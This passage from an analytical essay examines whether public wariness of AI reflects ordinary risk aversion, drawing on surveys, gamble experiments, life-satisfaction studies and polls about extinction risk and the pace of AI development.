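| Sure gain | +20 | +20 | +20 |
| Uncertain gain | 0 | +40 | +20 |
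| Gain or loss | −60 | +100 | +20 |
| Smaller sure gain | +5 | +5 | +5 |

Someone who is risk neutral about jobs would support the top three equally. If people support the uncertain gain less than the sure gain, they are risk averse even when nobody can lose a job. If they support the forecast with a possible loss even less, the reason could be its wider spread or loss aversion. Comparing support for the two sure gains shows how strongly people respond to the average when there is no risk, and whether women respond more strongly than men.

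Participants would also need to complete a choice list and the general risk question, preferably a week earlier so that neither set of answers influences the other. If wariness of AI is ordinary risk aversion, the most risk-averse people should react most to the uncertain forecasts, and any extra reaction among women should shrink when researchers compare equally risk-averse men and women. The forecasts should state that any job losses would fall on workers at random, because participants might otherwise assume that people like themselves would lose their jobs.

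A study like this would have to be large, because detecting a difference in reaction between two halves of a sample takes about four times as many people as detecting an average reaction of the same size. The study would also measure how people feel about gambling with other people's jobs, which may differ from how they feel about gambling with their own.

### Self-rated boldness and support for AI

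Jason Jeffrey Jones measured risk attitudes with the general risk question instead of a gamble. Between April 2024 and May 2026, 8,551 American adults rated their agreement with the statement "I support further development of artificial intelligence", which he scored from −3 to +3. Each extra point of willingness to take risks, on a scale from 0 to 10, was associated with 0.203 points more support (95% confidence interval 0.189 to 0.218). A person who answers 10 is therefore about two points more supportive, on average, than a person who answers 0.

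The table compares risk willingness with the other differences that he reports. The correlations are calculated from his confidence intervals.

| Difference between people | Difference in support | Correlation with support |
|---|---|---|
| One more point of risk willingness | 0.20 | 0.28 |
| Men compared with women | 0.67 | 0.20 |
| People who trust others compared with people who are careful | 0.22 | 0.06 |
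| Ten more years of age | 0.04 | 0.03 |

A correlation of 0.28 means that risk willingness accounts for about 8% of the variation in support. The correlation is modest, but it is more than twice the average of 0.13 that Frey and colleagues found between self-ratings and risky activities. People's self-rated willingness to take risks seems to predict their support for AI better than it usually predicts the risks they take.

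The survey's design may explain part of the link between boldness and support. The survey has six questions, pays 30 cents and takes most people less than two minutes. Anyone who tends to agree with statements or pick high numbers will score high on both measures. People may also want their answers to be consistent, so someone who has just endorsed a technology often described as dangerous may feel bolder than usual. Trust was only weakly related to support, and the trust question is less affected by a habit of giving high answers because people choose between two statements. Jones points out that allowing only two answers might also have hidden a closer relationship. Asking about risk a few weeks before asking about AI would reduce these problems.

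Jones reports the link between risk willingness and support for AI without controlling for anything else. Sex could explain part of the link, since men are both more willing to take risks and more supportive of AI. In YouGov's polling of Britons, the average man scores about 0.8 points higher on risk willingness than the average woman, assuming the scores roughly follow a bell curve. If the difference were the same in Jones's sample, controlling for sex would lower the slope only from 0.20 to about 0.18.

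The same figures suggest that self-rated willingness to take risks explains little of the gender gap. A difference of 0.8 points in willingness would account for about 0.15 points of the 0.67-point gap in support, or less than a quarter. Pew Research Center's *Women are more negative about the future of AI than men* (2026) reports that a gender gap still existed in February 2026, when American adults were surveyed about AI's impact over the next 20 years.

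Income may also matter, because richer people rate themselves as bolder and may expect to gain more from AI. The survey's most important gap is that it does not ask people how likely they think good and bad outcomes are. As with the activities that Weber, Blais and Betz studied, bold people may support AI because they think it is safer, not because they mind the danger less, and the slope would be the same in both cases.

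### Why support rose and then fell

Willingness to take risks is a stable trait, so it cannot easily explain why support changed direction in Jones's survey. Support rose by about 0.41 points a year until around 18 April 2025, then fell by about 0.98 points a year. For risk willingness alone to explain this, the average American would have to have become two points more willing to take risks in the first year and then more than five points less willing over the next 13 months, which is not plausible.

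Defenders of the risk-aversion view have a better explanation, which is that people may have come to see a wider range of possible outcomes from AI while their risk attitudes stayed the same. If so, support should have fallen most among the cautious, and the link between willingness to take risks and support should have strengthened. Jones did find that the slope grew by 0.023 a year, so support fell about 0.23 points a year faster among people who answer 0 than among people who answer 10. But the confidence interval runs from −0.002 to 0.048, so the slope may not have changed.

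Even if we accept that estimate, support also fell among the boldest people. The average decline over the whole period was about 0.33 points a year. If the average risk score was near 5, that implies declines of about 0.44 points a year among the most cautious people and 0.21 among the boldest. Greater uncertainty should have little effect on people who barely mind it, so the decline among the boldest suggests that expectations got worse among cautious and bold people alike.

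Support also fell faster among the young, with Jones's estimates implying a decline about 0.37 points a year faster for a 25-year-old than for a 65-year-old. If aversion to growing uncertainty had driven the decline, support should have fallen more slowly among the young, given how willing young Britons were to take YouGov's coin flip.

Politics and new complaints about AI fit the timing better. Republicans have been more supportive than Democrats since December 2024, the month after the Republican election victory. Jones suggests that people may favour a powerful technology more when their own party holds power. When he asked people to explain their answers, the odds that they mentioned water or electricity rose more than sixfold a year. A person can start to worry about data centres without becoming more averse to risk. Risk attitude might still help explain who supports AI at any one time,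 even if it explains little of the change in average support.

### Gambles compared with self-ratings

We can't directly compare the effect sizes in these two surveys, because Jones reports how support changes with boldness, while Borwein and colleagues' main result from the coin flip compares men and women who gave the same answer. But we can estimate what Jones would have found if he had used a gamble.

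If gambles measure the same trait as self-ratings, just with more noise, his correlation of 0.28 would shrink to about 0.18, based on Bagaïni and colleagues' reliability figures. If gambles predict support for AI only through the little they share with self-ratings, the correlation would be at most 0.05, and a survey would need about 3,100 people to have a good chance of detecting it. The correlation for a single coin-flip question could be lower than either estimate.

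In *The effects of risk preferences on consumers' reference-dependent choices for autonomous vehicles*, Liang, Qian and colleagues (2025) measured risk preferences with both a lottery experiment and self-reports. They found that risk-tolerant consumers were more inclined to choose self-driving cars, whether private or shared. This supports the risk-aversion view, although buying a car is a personal choice, like refusing modified food.

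In the same study, buyers were willing to pay 28,880 yuan more for a self-driving car if they were not liable for its crashes, about eight times what they would pay to save 1,000 yuan a year in running costs. They would pay 30,710 yuan more for better protection of their data. Even people who dislike risk may therefore accept the technology if someone else bears the cost when it fails.

### Self-driving cars and recommendation algorithms

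If risk aversion drives opposition to AI, it should matter more for uses that could go very badly. *Understanding Risk Preference and Risk Perception* (Wei, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 406 people about self-driving cars, a high-risk use, and recommendation algorithms, a low-risk one. Most leaned towards caution, but social and economic groups differed in how risk averse or risk seeking they were, and these differences varied between the two technologies. People may therefore not apply a general attitude to every kind of AI.

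The contrast is hard to attribute to risk alone. Self-driving cars are more dangerous than recommendation algorithms, but they are also less familiar, since most people have used recommendation algorithms for years and have never ridden in a car without a driver. With 406 people, the margin of error on a typical correlation is about 0.1 in either direction. If risk attitude had a correlation of 0.2 with opinions of one technology and 0.1 with opinions of the other, a sample of that size could easily fail to detect the difference.

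A stronger test would use two versions of the same technology. For example, researchers could measure people's general willingness to take risks, then ask them about a self-driving car limited to 20 miles an hour and one that drives on motorways. The two cars would be about equally familiar, and willingness to take risks should predict support for the faster one more strongly.

### Risk attitude compared with expected benefit

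In an earlier study, *What governs attitudes toward artificial intelligence adoption and governance?* (2023), O'Shaughnessy, Schiff and colleagues surveyed 3,524 American adults in May 2021, along with 425 students, most of them technology workers, who had just finished a graduate course in AI. Participants answered four questions about risk aversion in everyday life. They also said whether they and society would benefit from AI, whether people should use it, and whether it needed careful management or government regulation.

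The researchers analysed the public's answers with a structural equation model, which is a set of linked equations whose direction of cause and effect the researchers choose in advance. Leaving out the other variables, two of the equations look like this:

expected benefit = a × risk aversion

support for use = b × expected benefit + c × risk aversion

The total effect of risk aversion on support is c + a × b, where c is the direct effect and a × b is the effect through how much benefit people expect. With the invented values a = −0.2, b = 0.8 and c = −0.04, the total effect is −0.20, and four fifths of it comes from the change in expected benefit. A researcher who controlled for expected benefit would find only the direct effect of −0.04 and might conclude that risk aversion hardly matters.

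O'Shaughnessy and colleagues concluded that risk aversion is an important influence on attitudes to AI, along with individualism, egalitarianism and scepticism about technology. Their model fitted better when it included these four values, but the comparison removed all four at once, so it does not show how much risk aversion contributes by itself. Scepticism about technology may account for much of the improvement, because the questions used to measure it come close to asking for an opinion of AI. They ask whether people are worried about "where all this technology is leading" and uncomfortable with new technologies.

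They also found that expected benefit influenced support for using AI but not support for governing it. People's answers about benefit and use were very similar, which could mean that they support AI because they expect to gain from it, or that people who like AI say yes to both questions. The researchers assumed in their model that benefit drives support and never the reverse, and they acknowledge that a model with different causal links could fit the same data equally well.

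The students were 1.17 points more supportive of using AI than the public on a five-point scale, and expected more benefit for themselves (by 1.04 points) and for society (by 0.82). They were also less risk averse, but only by 0.27 standard deviations. For that difference to explain the whole gap in support, one standard deviation of risk aversion would have to change support by more than four points, the full range of the scale. Expected benefit matches the gap far better, as it did in the German surveys by Brauner and colleagues. The students were also younger, richer and mostly male, which may account for part of the gap.

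Experiments can avoid some of these problems by changing what people believe about the risks. *Benefit–Risk Perceptions and Public GenAI Acceptance* reports three such experiments with Chinese internet users. People who found generative AI useful and easy to use accepted it more, and scenarios describing its risks made people accept it less. A scenario about losing personal property had the largest effect, followed by one about harm to social welfare and then one about conflicts between technology and ethics. Researchers could measure people's risk attitudes before showing them these scenarios, then test whether cautious people react more strongly to the same information.

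## Whether people treat AI as a bet with known odds

Using gamble choices to explain views of AI makes most sense if the two decisions are alike. YouGov's coin flip had stated odds and a safe alternative, the result would affect only the person choosing, and the worst outcome was winning nothing. AI differs in all four ways. Some of these differences should make a cautious person warier of AI than their gamble choices suggest, but others could make them bolder.

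### Unknown odds

Nobody knows how likely AI is to go well, and experts' guesses differ widely. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (September 2026) collected several of them. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate, has put the chance that AI causes human extinction at 10% to 20%. Evan Hubinger, who leads a safety team at the AI company Anthropic, puts the chance of extinction within the next decade above 10%. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has given a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly", which need not mean extinction.

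The public is also divided. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reports an online Politico poll of 2,064 American adults from that same month. When asked about the risk that advanced AI would eventually destroy humanity, 17% called it almost certain, 20% significant and 26% moderate. In the survey by Eom and colleagues, 70% agreed that using AI in science and technology would have harmful unintended consequences and 52% agreed that it would have valuable ones, so at least a fifth agreed with both.

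Suppose someone with a γ of 2 would accept up to a 13% chance of extinction in return for ten times their present consumption, as in the illustration based on Charles I. Jones's work. They would accept a known 10% chance. If they knew only that the chance was between 5% and 15%, they might use the middle of the range and still accept. But someone averse to ambiguity gives extra weight to the worse end of the range, and would refuse if they acted as though the chance were 15%.

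Ambiguity aversion is common, but a large minority have the opposite preference. Stephen Dimmock and colleagues (2016) gave more than 3,000 people in a representative American panel choices like Ellsberg's, and found that 52% avoided the unknown odds, 38% preferred them and 10% were neutral. The preference also depends on the bet. In experiments with more than 500 participants, Martin Kocher, Amrei Lahno and Stefan Trautmann (2018) found ambiguity aversion when people had a moderate chance of winning money. When the chance of winning was low, or when people could lose money, they were neutral or preferred the unknown odds. A catastrophe caused by AI would be a loss, and many people think it unlikely, so choices between Ellsberg's bags may be a poor guide to how they feel about it.

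Unknown odds can also leave people without an opinion. Eileen Yam, who directs research on science and society at the Pew Research Center, told the 80,000 Hours podcast that 43% of American adults expected AI to harm them, 24% expected it to benefit them, and the remaining third were not sure. Only 10% of Americans could not decide about YouGov's coin flip. Unknown odds probably make the public somewhat warier of AI, but not necessarily the people who are most cautious about money, since risk aversion and ambiguity aversion don't always go together.

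### No safe option

Refusing AI has no guaranteed payoff like the $50,000 people get for refusing the coin flip, since people would go on dying of diseases that AI might have cured, and another country might build the technology anyway. Yam describes a similar worry among the people Pew surveys, who are wary of AI but also think they could lose out if they are too reluctant to use it.

Americans are split on whether it would be irresponsible not to create AI, given its potential benefits. When Eom and colleagues asked, about 36% agreed that it would be, 34% disagreed and 31% did neither. Only 26.5% agreed that creating AI is wrong whatever the benefits, while half disagreed. Most people therefore don't reject AI on principle, and the benefits they would lose without it could affect the decision for many of them.

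Someone who turns down a gamble can have $50,000 for certain, but a future without AI is uncertain. This difference matters little to a cautious person who thinks life without AI is fairly safe. A cautious person who thinks it is risky is choosing between two gambles, and people tend to be bolder when neither option is certain, as the common ratio effect shows. Some of the caution people show when offered a certain $50,000 may therefore disappear when they weigh a future with AI against one without it.

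The wording of a survey question can make one option resemble the sure payoff in a gamble. Politico asked people to choose between pausing AI development to reduce the risks, because AI is already "good enough", and continuing because advanced AI could bring significant benefits. The first option makes stopping sound like keeping a benefit people already have. Of the respondents, 48% chose pausing and 31% chose continuing.

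### Choosing for everyone

A person who flips YouGov's coin risks only their own $50,000, but a decision to build or ban a powerful AI system affects everybody. In most of the gambles that researchers have studied, whether people choose for themselves or for others seems to make little difference. In 2020, Evan Polman and Kaiyang Wu combined 128 comparisons from 71 papers and found that people took slightly more risk for others than for themselves. The average difference was about a tenth of a standard deviation, which means that if 50% of people would gamble for themselves, about 54% would gamble for somebody else. A 2019 meta-analysis by Eleonore Batteux and colleagues found no clear overall difference.

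People become much more cautious on behalf of others when whole lives are at stake. Cooper, Fredrich and colleagues (2025), in *Individual utilities of life satisfaction reveal inequality aversion unrelated to political alignment*, surveyed 300 people in the United Kingdom, with quotas for age, sex and party. Participants read descriptions of five lives. Person A loves their well-paid job, has a close family and plays sport almost every day. Person C finds work a little dull and wants stronger ties with family and friends. Person E is too ill to work and always lonely. The typical participant rated the five lives 10, 8, 6, 4 and 2 out of 10 for life satisfaction.

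Participants then made a series of imaginary medical decisions. In one, they chose between having life C for certain and taking a gamble that would lead to life B if it went well and life D if it went badly. The chance of the worse life started at 1 in 2 and fell each time a participant refused the gamble, to 1 in 5, 1 in 10, 1 in 100 and eventually 1 in a million. Participants also made the same choices in the role of policymakers. One policy gave everyone the same life, while the other gave some people a better life and the rest a worse one. Participants knew that the policy would affect them too, but not whether they would gain or lose.

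In the medical decisions, the median participant refused an even chance of the worse life but accepted a 1 in 5 chance. As a policymaker, the median participant refused a 1 in 5 chance but accepted 1 in 10. Excluding the gambles that involved death, 79% of participants were risk averse for themselves and 87% were averse to the unequal policy. Most participants (73%) were more cautious as policymakers than as patients. People who took more risks for themselves also tended to take more for society (a correlation of 0.62).

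This is more consistent with the meta-analyses than it seems. The medical decision affects one person, who either gains or loses, while the unequal policy is certain to benefit some people at the expense of others. Participants might therefore reject the policy because it is unfair, not because it is risky. This makes the study a better guide to how people feel about AI that enriches some workers and ruins others than about extinction, which would affect everyone alike. Where AI creates winners and losers, having to choose for everyone should make cautious people even more cautious.

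### When the worst outcome is death

In some of the same study's gambles, participants could accept life E for certain or risk death for a chance at the somewhat better life D. About a third accepted a 50% chance of death for themselves, and the median participant accepted a 20% chance. They were far more careful as policymakers. The median participant refused a policy that would kill 1 in 10 people but accepted one that would kill 1 in 100.

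Combining these answers gives an estimate of the risk of death someone should accept for a much better life. If a person will accept at most a chance p of falling one step in return for a chance 1 − p of rising one step, the fall must matter to them (1 − p)/p times as much as the rise. For the median participant's own life, Cooper and colleagues put this ratio at 2.2 for each step. If moving from B to A is worth 1 unit, moving from C to B is worth 2.2, from D to C about 4.8, from E to D about 10.6, and from death to E about 23.4. The total from death to A is 42 units. Someone with life B would risk 41 units to gain 1, so they should accept no more than a 2.4% chance of death.

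The table shows the same calculation for each starting point. For policies, the ratio is 6.1 for each step between lives and 30.6 for the step down to death.

| Present life | Typical rating out of 10 | Highest acceptable chance of death in return for life A, for oneself | Same, as a policy for everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| B | 8 | 2.4% | 0.01% |
| C | 6 | 7.6% | 0.1% |
| D | 4 | 19% | 0.6% |
| E | 2 | 44% | 3.8% |

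The exact figures are not very reliable, because errors multiply from one step to the next and the expected-utility model fitted only about half the participants well. People also tend to overweight small chances, and when Cooper and colleagues corrected for this, the participants looked less risk averse. It is easier to believe the overall pattern, which is that people who are fairly content have little to gain from an even better life and a lot to lose, while people who are struggling might reasonably accept a serious risk of death.

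Extinction would also end humanity's future, but most people don't seem to put much weight on that by default. In 2019, Stefan Schubert, Lucius Caviola and Nadira Faber asked British and American participants to compare three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80% of humanity, and one that kills everyone. Most people thought extinction was the worst. But most also thought the difference between no catastrophe and 80% dead was greater than the difference between 80% dead and extinction, even though humanity could recover from losing 80%. They seemed to be thinking mainly of the people who would die.

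Participants' answers changed when the researchers told them that humanity would otherwise have an extremely good future. Most then judged losing the last 20% to be the greater loss. Promising people a utopia could therefore make them more cautious about extinction, if they think humanity might reach it later by a safer route.

In five studies in the United States and China, Matthew Coleman and colleagues (2023) found that people wanted society to spend much more on preventing human extinction, but ranked it as one important issue among several. The median American put the chance of extinction this century at 5% and thought preventing it should be the highest priority only if the chance reached about 30%.

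Voters seem to treat AI in much the same way. In *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026), 27% of 3,008 registered American voters said AI was likely to make humanity extinct, but only 6% named it as one of their top two issues. A quarter of all voters expected extinction but did not name AI, and about 2% expected extinction and named it. Voters who expected extinction were therefore hardly more likely to name AI (about 7%) than everyone else (5% or 6%). *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) tested messages about AI on 1,063 people and found that those about jobs and children had the most potential to mobilise them, while those about existential risk had the least in every demographic group. Both results predate September 2026, when a researcher's resignation post drew more than 110 million views and brought the debate about extinction to a mass audience.

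The possibility of death should make a cautious person much less willing to gamble on AI than on a coin flip. Whether the risk is mass death or extinction probably makes less difference, unless something prompts them to think about the long-term future.

### Polls on speed and safety

No representative survey appears to have asked people whether to go ahead with AI given stated odds of both a very good and a very bad outcome, or asked for the highest chance of catastrophe they would accept. The closest polls ask people to choose between speed and safety without giving any numbers.

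Axios' *Americans to business* (2025) reports a result from the Axios Harris 100 survey of Americans. Balara's *Voters say go slow on AI development* (2025) describes a Fox News poll of registered voters that mentioned competition with China. For *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), the AI Policy Institute, a think tank, asked 1,007 likely voters from online opt-in panels in June 2026 to choose between pairs of policies, including a ban on systems more powerful than today's until research proves them safe. Sputnik's *民调：大多数美国人认为人工智能毁灭人类的风险真实存在* (2026), a Chinese-language article by the Russian state news agency, reports a further result from Politico's poll. The table shortens the wording of each option.

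| Poll | More cautious option | Chose it | Less cautious option | Chose it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Axios Harris, 2025 | create AI slowly and get it right first time, even if this delays breakthroughs | 77% | develop AI quickly to speed up breakthroughs, even if this means mistakes | 23% |
| Fox News, December 2025 | develop AI carefully to manage risks to the US | about 80% | advance rapidly to stay ahead of countries like China | about 20% |
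| AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | mandatory safety standards | 78% | no regulation | 8% |
| AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | temporary ban on more powerful AI | 63% | no regulation | 17% |
| AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | temporary ban on more powerful AI | 21% | mandatory safety standards | 66% |
| Politico, September 2026 | pause, because AI is good enough | 48% | continue, because of the benefits | 31% |
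| Politico, September 2026 | let the US fall behind if safer AI requires it | 43% | accept the risk to keep the US in the lead | 37% |

Caution is most popular when it seems to require little sacrifice. Polls by Fox News and Politico both mentioned competition between countries, but caution led by about 60 points in the Fox poll and 6 in Politico's. Voters who chose "careful" development in the Fox poll could assume that America would stay ahead anyway, whereas Politico's respondents had to accept that it might not. The polls also differed in sample and date, so wording may not explain the whole gap.

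Support for safety standards is weak evidence of risk aversion, because a risk-neutral person could easily want them too. Suppose unregulated AI has an 80% chance of raising incomes by 40% and a 20% chance of lowering them by 40%, an average gain of 24%. If standards reduced the gain to 35% but halved the chance of the loss, the average gain would rise to 27.5%. Everyone should then prefer the standards, whatever their γ. The choice between a ban and no regulation is closer to a gamble, but voters may have chosen the ban because they expect unregulated AI to do more harm than good. In an NBC News poll, 57% of registered voters said that AI's costs outweigh its benefits and 34% said the opposite (Washington Times, 2026).

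An older poll gives a better hint of caution among people who expect a net gain. Rethink Priorities (2023), a research organisation, estimated that 48% of American adults expected AI to do more good than harm and 31% expected more harm than good. Yet 51% supported a pause on some kinds of AI research and only 25% opposed it. So at least 23% of adults, nearly half of the optimists, expected AI to do more good than harm but did not oppose a pause. Risk aversion could explain this, but so could the belief that a pause would do little harm and make AI safer. Optimists were still more likely than other people to oppose the pause, as we would expect if people judge AI by the effects they think it will have.

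Many people seem to want a different bet from the choice between AI and no AI. In the AI Policy Institute poll, 86% agreed that the most powerful systems should have a guaranteed off switch. If such a switch worked, society could develop AI and stop if things went badly, an option that a coin flip doesn't offer. This would remove much of the risk without giving up the gains. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* similarly reports that Americans want to slow AI development but not stop it. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that 64% hold that view, while 27% think the pace is about right and 8% think it is too slow. These answers are compatible with a moderate γ and with almost any belief about the odds, because they don't require anyone to choose between AI and no AI.

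In the AI Policy Institute's poll, 73% of voters aged 65 and over were more concerned than excited about AI, compared with 41% of those aged 18 to 34. The risk-aversion view predicts this pattern, since older people are less willing to gamble, but Eom and colleagues found the reverse when they asked how risky AI would be for society. Older people may be less excited about AI without thinking it more dangerous. Because the age pattern depends on the question, it is weaker evidence against the risk-aversion view than it would seem from Eom and colleagues' figures alone.

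### A 90% chance of utopia

One website states the odds of both outcomes in an online vote. It asks visitors to imagine that experts know how to build artificial superintelligence and that the world must decide by majority vote whether to let them. In this scenario, building it has a 90% chance of creating a utopia, in which AI cures all diseases, people can live as long as they want, and everyone is richer than today's richest person, and a 10% chance of killing everyone. The website also quotes prominent researchers and executives who have put the risk of catastrophe at 10% or more.

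This question is much closer to YouGov's coin flip than any of the polls above. It removes the ambiguity and makes clear that the choice binds everyone. But we can't infer public opinion from the results, because people choose whether to vote. Suppose 30% of the public would vote yes, and these people are three times as likely as the rest to come across the website and vote. The result would then be 56% in favour, and more votes from the same mix of people would not correct it.

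People who seek out discussions of AI risk can hold very unusual views. Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, surveyed the audience of a Harvard event about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The audience's median estimate of the chance that unimpeded AI development would lead to extinction or severe disempowerment was near 50%, compared with about 5% among AI researchers. Readers of a science website can also be unrepresentative. In Live Science's *'There's no shoving that genie back in the bottle'*, 46% of more than 1,700 readers said AI development must stop now. Researchers could just as easily ask a representative sample the 90–10 question, and could vary the odds from person to person to find the point at which support falls below half.

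Naming both outcomes also matters in a dispute about much smaller risks. Some people argue that a large majority would want great caution towards any technology with a 1% chance of causing extinction. Critics accept that most people would probably agree with such a statement in a survey, but doubt that their agreement would mean much. "Great caution" could mean regulating AI or shutting it down. The statement also leaves out the benefits, which people usually weigh against the risks when deciding whether to adopt a technology. The critics add that answers to abstract questions are a poor guide to behaviour, since many people tell pollsters they are wary of genetically modified food but happily eat it.

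The critics are right about the benefits. Even with a γ of 3, someone in Charles I. Jones's second model should accept a 1% chance of extinction for growth of 10% a year. The food example is less convincing, because a shopper can eat modified food and still want strict rules for new products. Mentioning the benefits also doesn't guarantee that people will accept the risk. The Future of Life Institute's *Americans want regulation or prohibition of superhuman AI* reports a survey of 2,000 American adults in the autumn of 2025. Participants read short descriptions of advanced AI and answered questions about its benefits and risks. Even so, 64% said that nobody should develop superhuman AI until it is proven safe and controllable, or that nobody should ever develop it. However, the survey gave them no odds, and the institute campaigns for tighter control of AI.

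Axios argues for caution by observing that almost nobody would tolerate a 10% risk of catastrophe from a plane, a drug or a nuclear reactor. The public does seem to think AI needs approval in advance. In the AI Policy Institute's poll, 68% of voters preferred a formal review like the one for new drugs, while 20% preferred a light-touch approach. In Demand Progress' *AI Safety Toplines* (2025), 76% of 2,000 American adults said AI companies should have to prove their systems safe before releasing them.

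But the comparison leaves out the benefits too. A passenger who refuses a dangerous plane loses very little, because they can take a safer one. The risk would also recur with every flight, so someone who took ten would have a 65% chance of dying. The reactor is more like AI, because an accident would harm people who never agreed to the risk, but there are other ways to generate electricity. Axios also points out that a 10% estimate inside an AI lab can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty, whereas estimates of plane crash risk are based on long experience.

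Whether a drug is worth a 10% risk of death depends on the patient. Nobody would take that risk to cure a cold, but someone with a fatal illness might be glad to. The life-satisfaction gambles suggest that the risks people would take for themselves also depend on how well their lives are going. At 10%, the median participant should refuse to gamble a good life for an even better one, but should accept if they are lonely and struggling to pay the bills.
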